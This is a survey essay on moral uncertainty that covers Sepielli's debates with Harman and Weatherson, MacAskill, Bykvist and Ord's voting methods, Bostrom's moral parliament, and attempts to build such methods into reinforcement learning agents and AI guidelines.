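Harman also describes Mary, who mistakenly believes that a certain bad way of reasoning is good. Applying it to her evidence would lead her to believe P, which the evidence doesn't support. Harman says Mary should not believe P, since thinking that a way of reasoning is good does not make it good. By analogy, thinking that an act might be wrong does not give anyone a reason against it.

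Sepielli could say that he means a different "ought" that is relative to moral beliefs alone. Harman grants that there is such an "ought" but thinks it uninteresting. In her example, Nora knows that Tom says the earth is only 6,000 years old and that scientists agree it is older. If Nora went only by what Tom says, she ought to believe that the earth is 6,000 years old, but nobody has any use for that "ought". Sepielli agrees about Nora, and compares her case to considering only the reasons in favour of a tattoo of the monster Cthulhu, such as its value as a conversation starter. But he thinks an "ought" based on the probabilities of moral views is different, because a morally uncertain person needs it to work out her best try.

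Sepielli distinguishes orders of subjective rightness. First-order rightness depends on the probabilities of the ordinary facts and on which moral theory is actually true, while second-order rightness depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. The two can recommend different acts, and neither outranks the other, so there may be no overall answer about what is subjectively right. Similarly, believing P is irrational for Mary given her evidence but rational given her belief about good reasoning. If she thought the reasoning was good and still refused to draw the conclusion, she would resemble someone who decides which act is right and then fails to do it. Sepielli thinks Harman's account misses this fault.

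Sepielli argues that we don't need an overall verdict, because the orders never seem to conflict from the agent's viewpoint. If she is certain of a moral theory, she can follow it. If she isn't, she cannot guide herself by whichever theory is true, so only the second order is useful to her.

Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor, looks like a counterexample. Drug A will very likely relieve her patient's skin complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill is certain that A is not objectively the best choice, but she is also certain that she should prescribe it. Sepielli replies that she faces no further question about which "ought" to obey, because she already took into account that A isn't the best treatment when she judged it to be her best try.

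This seems a good description of Jill's deliberation. But an adviser who knows the true moral theory can still see that the orders conflict, and Sepielli gives the adviser no overall verdict to pass on. He also concedes much to Harman, since he keeps her standard as the first order, and he notes that they still disagree about whether the second order matters. He suspects that his critics would weigh the chances as he does if they had a serious moral doubt themselves. They probably would, but this shows only that the practice comes naturally, not that it is correct.

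Our factual beliefs sometimes depend on our moral ones, as when we trust a witness partly because we share her moral outlook. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski (2019) argues that existing views on both sides of the debate have unacceptable implications in such cases, and that only people who think moral uncertainty matters can adopt his solution.

### Weatherson and moral fetishism

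Weatherson's objection is about motives. In "Running Risks Morally" (2014), he describes Carla, who is about to add a powder to a cake. The powder is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Martha is deciding whether to eat a steak, which she thinks is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson agrees that Carla would be acting wrongly even if the powder turned out to be sweetener, but he thinks Martha does wrong by eating the steak only if eating meat really is wrong.

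Weatherson asks what would move Martha to turn the steak down. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if eating meat is permissible, she doesn't have to. So she must be moved by a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. Michael Smith had argued in 1994 that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, and that caring only about doing what is right, as such, is a fetish. Weatherson compares Martha to Bob, who is confident that stopping at an art gallery would do him no good but gives a little credence to a theory on which appreciating art is part of a good life. Weatherson thinks this gives Bob no reason to stop. In his book *Normative Externalism* (2019), he defends the broader view that what matters is living up to the correct principles, not one's own.

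Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, denies both of the argument's main premises: that Martha must be moved by rightness as such, and that this would be a bad motive. He adds that even a bad motive would not show that the rule she follows is false.

On the first point, he argues that Martha can be moved by the cow's suffering itself. If her credence that animal suffering matters is 0.5, she may care about it to some degree, though less than if she were sure, much as people will drive to a shop they think may be open. If asked why she is refusing the steak, she will probably mention the risk of doing wrong, but perhaps only because answering "the cow's interests" would suggest that she had made up her mind. Smith himself later held that the force of a moral judgment depends partly on how confident the person is.

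Weatherson accepts that being moved by something more specific than rightness, such as a wish to avoid a vice, is not fetishistic, but he thinks other concerns could easily outweigh it. Sepielli replies that Martha may be worried about doing something tantamount to murder, and very little could outweigh that.

Sepielli then supposes that Martha does have to be moved by rightness. Smith's target was a person with no other basic concern, whereas Martha can care directly about people and animals when she is sure what matters and fall back on rightness when she isn't. Weatherson had replied that if a person has both concerns at once, her other concerns might override her concern for rightness, but Sepielli's agent has them on different occasions. *One Thought Too Few* (2017) goes further and argues that concern for rightness as such is sometimes necessary. Sepielli also asks what Martha should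 do instead. If she ignores her doubt and eats the steak, she is being reckless by her own standards, and recklessness is hardly a better motive.

His last point seems the strongest. A person who keeps a promise only to impress her neighbours has a poor motive, but she should still keep the promise.

Bob's case remains slightly awkward for Sepielli, because visiting a gallery just in case sounds fussy. This may be because so little is at stake. If Bob suspected that a life without art was wasted, going would be more natural.

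Sepielli thinks that moral inquiry provides the best support for the view that moral uncertainty should change what we do. He argues that we should think harder about difficult moral questions, such as whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, simply because the answers are uncertain. Weatherson agrees that moral deliberation is good practice, which he describes as an attempt to systematize and reconcile our values. Sepielli thinks Weatherson's account explains at most why people with mistaken views should think more, and not why someone who happens to have the right answer should also keep thinking. He compares this person to a medical researcher who has guessed correctly but should still keep doing research until the evidence is in.

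### Doubts about the rule itself

Someone who is unsure about morality may also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty, such as whether to maximize expected value or follow the most likely theory. She can look for a further rule, but then she may doubt that rule as well. Sepielli points out that his critics face the same regress, since a person can also doubt the rules for acting on factual uncertainty, such as the precautionary rule in the asteroid case.

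One problem is that rules at different levels can conflict. In *What to do when you don't know what to do when you…* (2014), Sepielli imagines that Solomon must decide whether to jail Norman, a murderer, as retribution. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a good reason to punish. A writer on moral uncertainty advises him to free Norman, because freeing him would be much better if retribution is no reason to punish. Solomon thinks it is right to jail Norman and does so.

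If the author insists that Solomon was irrational, she disregards his view about how to handle uncertainty, even though she wrote her book because she thought people's moral doubts should count. If she says he was rational, her advice no longer applies to anyone who disagrees with it.

Sepielli distinguishes perspectival rationality, which concerns how things look from where the agent stands, from systemic rationality, which concerns how the agent's attitudes and actions fit together. He thinks there may be no single systemically rational choice for Solomon, because systemic rationality comes in orders that can conflict. Freeing Norman fits Solomon's credences about retribution, while jailing Norman fits Solomon's view about how to act on those credences. This removes the contradiction, but the author can no longer say that Solomon should follow her advice overall.

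The other problem is that, on Sepielli's own account, no rule can guide a person who consciously doubts the rules at every level. He answers that she may become sure what to do without becoming sure of any rule. Suppose one moral theory favours option A and is slightly more probable, while its rival favours option B and has more at stake. A rule of following the more probable theory favours A, while a rule of hedging, which gives weight to the stakes, favours B.

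Sepielli says he is far more confident in hedging than in following the likelier theory, so suppose his credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also, as he does, that B is worth 10 and A −10 if hedging is correct, and the reverse if it isn't. He can apply either rule to his doubt about the rules themselves. If he follows the likelier rule, he hedges and does B. If he weighs the stakes, B is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 and A is worth −6, so he again does B. He still doesn't know which rule is correct at either level, but he can be sure that B is his best try.

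The example assumes that the same amount is at stake under both rules. Suppose instead that the gap in value between A and B were more than four times as large under the rule of following the likelier theory as under the hedging rule. Weighing the stakes would then favour A, while following the likelier rule would still favour B. So the argument depends on comparisons of value between rules for handling uncertainty, and these seem no easier to justify than comparisons between moral theories.

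The rules are also less likely to agree when a person has more options or distinguishes many degrees of caution. Sepielli accepts this, but says that in practice people think in broad terms, such as "eat meat" or "don't eat meat". He adds that partial agreement is useful too. If every rule she takes seriously ranks A and B above four other options, she can rule out those four, even if she can't choose between A and B.

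Tarsney sees no reason to expect the rules to always converge. If a rational person never gives zero credence to a logically possible rule, then at every level she will have some credence in rules that disagree. The set of options that might be permissible may then never shrink. Even if it did shrink to a stable shortlist, she would need a rule for choosing from it, and she could doubt that rule as well.

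In a 2014 essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli gives another reason why the regress does not paralyse us. He distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which brings a feeling of having no direction, from dispositional uncertainty, which is our attitude to anything we wouldn't bet our lives on. He is dispositionally uncertain even about what the strings on a guitar are, but he can simply play a chord. On a banjo he is consciously uncertain, so he can only try to play one. We need a rule only when we are consciously uncertain, and we usually stop being so after a step or two of the regress.

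Sepielli recognizes that this explains how we manage to act but not whether we act well. He imagines a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for your child. She might prescribe it despite her doubts, or she might drink some coffee, feel a rush of confidence and then prescribe it. Confidence that came from coffee would not reassure you. Rules for handling uncertainty therefore only postpone moral recklessness, because unless a person reaches real certainty at some level, she will eventually have to act despite her doubts.

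Sepielli still thinks it is better to leap later. A leap is rarely arbitrary, since even the doubtful doctor knows not to prescribe turpentine. More often, a person who leaps is acting on a rule she has never examined. Once she sees that other rules are also plausible, carrying on as before would mean giving them no weight.

Tarsney finds the appeal to conscious uncertainty too lax, because feeling sure does not free anyone from the responsibility to consider that she might be wrong. He would stop the regress with a single rule, the enkratic principle, which binds people whatever they believe about it. It roughly requires a person to act in line with her beliefs about what she has reason to do. Doubts about further rules then become doubts about how best to apply this principle, and a person with limited time can stop deliberating when more thought is no longer worthwhile. This solution gives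 Weatherson part of what he wanted, since at least one norm holds regardless of what people believe. But Tarsney thinks the regress supports this status only for the enkratic principle, not for the moral truths Weatherson had in mind.

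## What MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord added, and how the ideas reached AI

MacAskill and colleagues side with Sepielli against Weatherson and Harman, and most of their 2020 book is about how to act given that view. Their default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. This rule is the same as the expectation view. In a footnote, they allow for a more cautious rule if caution is also right for factual uncertainty, so they are close to the looser view that Sepielli defended in 2018.

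MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord write that the expectation view had received little positive argument. This undersells Sepielli's dissertation, which they credit for one of their own arguments. According to that argument, we use the same decision rule when we are uncertain about many kinds of claim, biological or not, necessary or contingent, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral claims.

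The book adds a case in which a person cannot tell whether her uncertainty is factual or moral. Sophie is sure that she must not eat persons, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience, a factual matter, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it could be worth her spending a lot to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner. That seems bizarre, which is a reason to doubt the view that we should take precautions against factual risks but not against moral ones.

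They also show how rough comparisons of stakes can guide a decision. Peter Singer argues that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as letting a child drown. Saving a life through charity cost about $3,200 on the estimate they use. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much for even a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child, but they are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as high. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in his view should give, while someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money.

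MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deal with the guidance regress more briefly than Sepielli does. They argue that human minds are limited, so nobody is uncertain at every level, and that a person should follow the rule at the first level where she is no longer uncertain. They admit that this advice applies even to people who doubt it.

### Theories that only rank options

The expectation view requires each theory to provide both a ranking of options and the sizes of the gaps between them. Kant's ethics plausibly provides only a ranking. On his theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories they borrow from the study of elections, treating each theory as a voter and the credence in it as its number of votes.

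In their example, Julia is a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and kill several people. She can convict him, call for a retrial or acquit him, and she divides her credence between three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
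| Deontological | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

She should convict under both My Favourite Theory and the rule of doing what is most likely to be right, even though a retrial is at least second best on every theory. The *Borda rule* takes this into account by giving an option one point for each option below it in a theory's ranking, multiplying the points by the credence in that theory, and adding up the results. A retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

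Many election theorists prefer methods that always elect an option if it beats each rival head to head. Those methods also favour the retrial, but under them, a person who becomes more confident in a theory can switch to an option that is worse according to that theory, which never happens under the Borda rule. This defect matters more for someone whose confidence in theories changes than for a fixed electorate.

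The Borda rule has a fault that Sepielli found in Lockhart's principle of equity. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that ranks A above B, and 0.4 in one that ranks B above A. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add C, which comes last on the first theory and between B and A on the second. B scores 1.4 and A scores 1.2, so adding an option that nobody would choose has reversed the choice. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that, on their account, a person's choices in different situations may not fit a single ranking.

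### Theories that cannot be compared

Other theories give the sizes of differences in value but share no common unit. In the book's example, which compares utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. If both women are 16, giving the drug to both rather than one adds 9 units of value on utilitarianism and 1 on prioritarianism (√25 − √16). If both are 64, it adds 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on prioritarianism. Setting the exchange rate by treating the second woman's gain as equally important on both theories therefore gives 9 to 1 at age 16 and about 17 to 1 at age 64.

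For these cases MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*. It rescales the theories' values so that every theory's values have the same variance, a standard measure of spread around the average. One then weights the rescaled values by credence and adds them up as usual.

Lockhart's principle equalizes only the distance between the best and the worst option. If four options score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on one theory and 1, ½, ½ and 0 on another, both sets already run from 0 to 1, so the principle would not rescale them. But two options picked at random differ by 0.67 on average on the first theory and by 0.5 on the second, so the first theory tends to have more influence. MacAskill and colleagues think that rival theories should have "equal say", apart from differences in credence, and they argue that only variance voting achieves this.

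MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord offer equal say as an answer to Sepielli's complaint that Lockhart's scale is arbitrary. The answer is only partial, because Sepielli also denied that moral theories are the kind of thing one can treat fairly. The proposal is easier to accept as a fallback. Someone who can't compare two theories still has to act, and equalizing the spread of the two theories' values at least keeps an arbitrary choice of units from determining the result.

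### What a comparison can rest on

The book divides accounts of comparison into structural ones, which use only the pattern of a theory's ranking (such as its extremes, its spread or the ratios between its gaps), and non-structural ones, which also use the theory's content. Sepielli's 2009 background-ranking method is structural because it matches theories by their ratios. His later proposals are non-structural because they appeal to blame or to what a person holds fixed when she starts to doubt.

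An example with two versions of utilitarianism shows why the division matters. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She is sure that she should add up welfare, but gives equal credence to the view that only human welfare counts and the view that chimpanzee welfare counts as much as human welfare.

| Option | Only humans count | Chimpanzees count equally | Expected value |
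|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug has the highest expected value, though Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong. She could not choose it under any rule that required her to follow one of her theories.

The calculation assumes that Anne's welfare matters equally in both columns. This non-structural comparison seems right because the two views differ only about animals. If Susan could instead save either one human or ten chimpanzees, with equal benefits to each, saving the human would be better by 1 on the first view, and saving the chimpanzees would be better by 9 on the second. Variance voting, applied to this choice alone, would treat the two differences as equal, even though Susan knows the second is nine times as large. It should be used only when the content of the theories doesn't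 determine how their differences in value compare.

Much of the book grew out of MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). In it, he held that a moral theory often includes an account of the nature of value as well as a ranking of options. Two theories can therefore rank all options the same way while more is at stake on one of them. This supports Sepielli's claim that people can be unsure which of these versions of a theory is correct.

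### Can a non-cognitivist be morally uncertain?

All these methods assume that a person can be more or less sure of a moral claim. Michael Smith argued that non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval instead of ordinary beliefs, cannot explain these degrees of certainty. Moral judgments vary both in how sure the person is and in how much she thinks is at stake. Someone may be almost certain that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, and barely suspect that eating meat is gravely wrong. The strength of her disapproval can represent either her certainty or the importance she gives the matter, but not both.

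In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (2012), Sepielli replied that any version of non-cognitivism that has a chance of solving the Frege–Geach problem can also meet Smith's challenge. The Frege–Geach problem concerns sentences such as "If lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong." A person can accept this sentence without disapproving of lying, so the meaning of "wrong" can't simply be the disapproval she expresses when she calls something wrong.

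Mark Schroeder had tried to solve the problem by giving moral judgments more structure. On his account, to think that lying is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for lying, where "being for" is a general attitude of support. The strength of a person's support can then represent her certainty, and the amount of blame she supports can represent the seriousness of the wrong. Sepielli need not be a non-cognitivist to make his argument, since he claims only that a workable non-cognitivism would be able to represent both.

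Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson published a reply, "Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude", in the same year. MacAskill and colleagues draw on it in their chapter on the subject in the 2020 book, and conclude that moral uncertainty is a significant problem for non-cognitivists. One difficulty is that certainty has a maximum, but it is unclear what supporting something to the maximum degree would be. Another is that non-cognitivists have to put moral and ordinary judgments on one scale, since we can be surer that torture is wrong than that it will rain. This is hard if the first judgment is an attitude of support and the second is a belief. Schroeder treats ordinary beliefs as a kind of being for as well, which might supply the scale, but it means accepting an ambitious theory of all belief to explain moral doubt.

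### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a different approach in a 2009 blog post. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to one's credence in the theory. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides.

Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and another has 40, and they disagree about two issues. On the first theory, the first issue matters ten times as much as the second, and on the other theory the reverse is true. If the majority won each vote, the larger group would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore imagined the delegates acting as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

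Each group has 11 units at stake on its own theory. Without a deal, the larger group expects 60% of its units, or 6.6, and the smaller group expects 40%, or 4.4. If each group gives way on the issue that matters less to it, each gets 10.

This bargain never uses an exchange rate between the theories. Calculating an expectation would require one for each issue, to tell whether the difference on the less probable theory was more than one and a half times as large as on the other. The drawback is that a theory's influence depends only on its credence, even if far more is at stake on that theory across every issue. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in a 2021 report. They favoured a version with proportional chances of winning and treated other approaches to moral uncertainty as parliaments with different rules.

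### Moral uncertainty in reinforcement learning

One early attempt to build such methods into a machine used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave their program a separate reward and a fixed credence for each moral theory. The program moved around small grids based on the trolley problem. It could let a trolley hit a group of 1 to 10 people, or step on a switch that sent the trolley towards one bystander. The utilitarian reward counted everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counted only the harm that the program caused.

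Ecoffet and Lehman first tried a plain expectation and ran into the arbitrary unit problem. When they multiplied the deontological values by ten, the program's choices changed.

They then tried what they called Nash voting, which works somewhat like a parliament. They trained a neural network for each theory to cast a limited number of votes for or against each action, and weighted the votes by credence. With one trolley problem, each network did best by casting all its votes, so the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. With two problems, the networks saved some votes for the second, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

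In another grid, the program could also push a large man in front of the trolley. Pushing him was the best option under utilitarianism, doing nothing was the best under deontology, and flipping the switch was a compromise. Nash voting almost never chose the switch. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close, and it responded to the stakes even in a single problem.

Variance voting failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harmed a great many people and was the worst option on both theories. The program never chose it, but once it was available, the program did nothing in many cases where it had previously used the switch. Doomsday increased the variance of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, so equalizing the variances weakened the utilitarian case for the switch. In a simplified one-step version that always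 has ten people on the track, adding doomsday raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to use the switch from 0.5 to about 0.77.

Sepielli had described the same kind of reversal in his 2013 paper on Lockhart. Ecoffet and Lehman cite that paper once, in a list of philosophical work on moral uncertainty. They take the framework and variance voting from MacAskill's thesis, and they thank Ord for comments on a draft.

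Ecoffet and Lehman's most original result concerns sequences of actions, which the philosophers had mostly set aside. In one grid, the program had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. With a standard learning method, it often lied and then didn't push. The method calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if a push would follow, but deontology prevailed at the next step. Lying without pushing is worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed the problem by updating each theory's values based on the action the program actually took next.

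These were toy worlds, and the designers supplied both the credences and the moral values. The experiments are a good test of the voting rules, but they do not show that a machine can recognize a moral problem.

### Whose uncertainty?

Much work on AI alignment deals with a machine that is unsure what its users want. This resembles moral uncertainty, as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, but the machine can learn what users want by asking them or watching what they do. Those methods may not settle a moral question, such as whether animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, because the users may be as unsure as the machine or confidently wrong.

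Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, build explicitly on MacAskill and colleagues, but mostly use a credence to represent the share of people who favour a theory. A credence of 0.5 then describes a divided population, in which every individual may be certain. This changes the case for equal say, because people have a claim to fair treatment, whereas Sepielli could object that theories do not.

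Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a stock of insulin. The robot has little time to predict consequences, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of evaluations that rely on such predictions, and they do this separately for each option. As a result, saving the patient has the higher weighted total, 2.61 against 2.2, even though saving the insulin is better on both theories in the example, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3.

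They defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. But the result depends on where the second theory's zero point is set. If we subtract 3 from both of its values, the insulin comes out ahead, 1 to 0. Moving the zero point doesn't change how an ordinary expectation ranks the options, but it does here because the weights differ between options. The method therefore needs a meaningful zero point as well as a common unit.

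Other systems resemble the philosophical proposals more loosely. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that handles conflicts between moral theories its stakeholders believe to different degrees. The planner can rank one theory strictly above another, so that the higher theory prevails however much is at stake according to the lower one. This is closer to My Favourite Theory than to anything Sepielli defended.

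*MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, has a language model choose from a menu of ways to handle moral uncertainty, including picking the most probable answer, maximizing expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome. These options match familiar positions in the debate, but that alone does not show that they came from Sepielli. The model also faces the problem behind the guidance regress, since it has to choose a rule for handling uncertainty without a further rule for making that choice.

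Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, is less formal. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open factual ones, and to spread its confidence over different ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework. This is close to Sepielli's premise that people can reasonably be unsure about morality, but the constitution contains no formula for turning that uncertainty into a decision. Amanda Askell, one of its main authors, contributed two examples to the book by MacAskill and colleagues. This links her to the literature on moral uncertainty but does not establish that the constitution drew on Sepielli's work.
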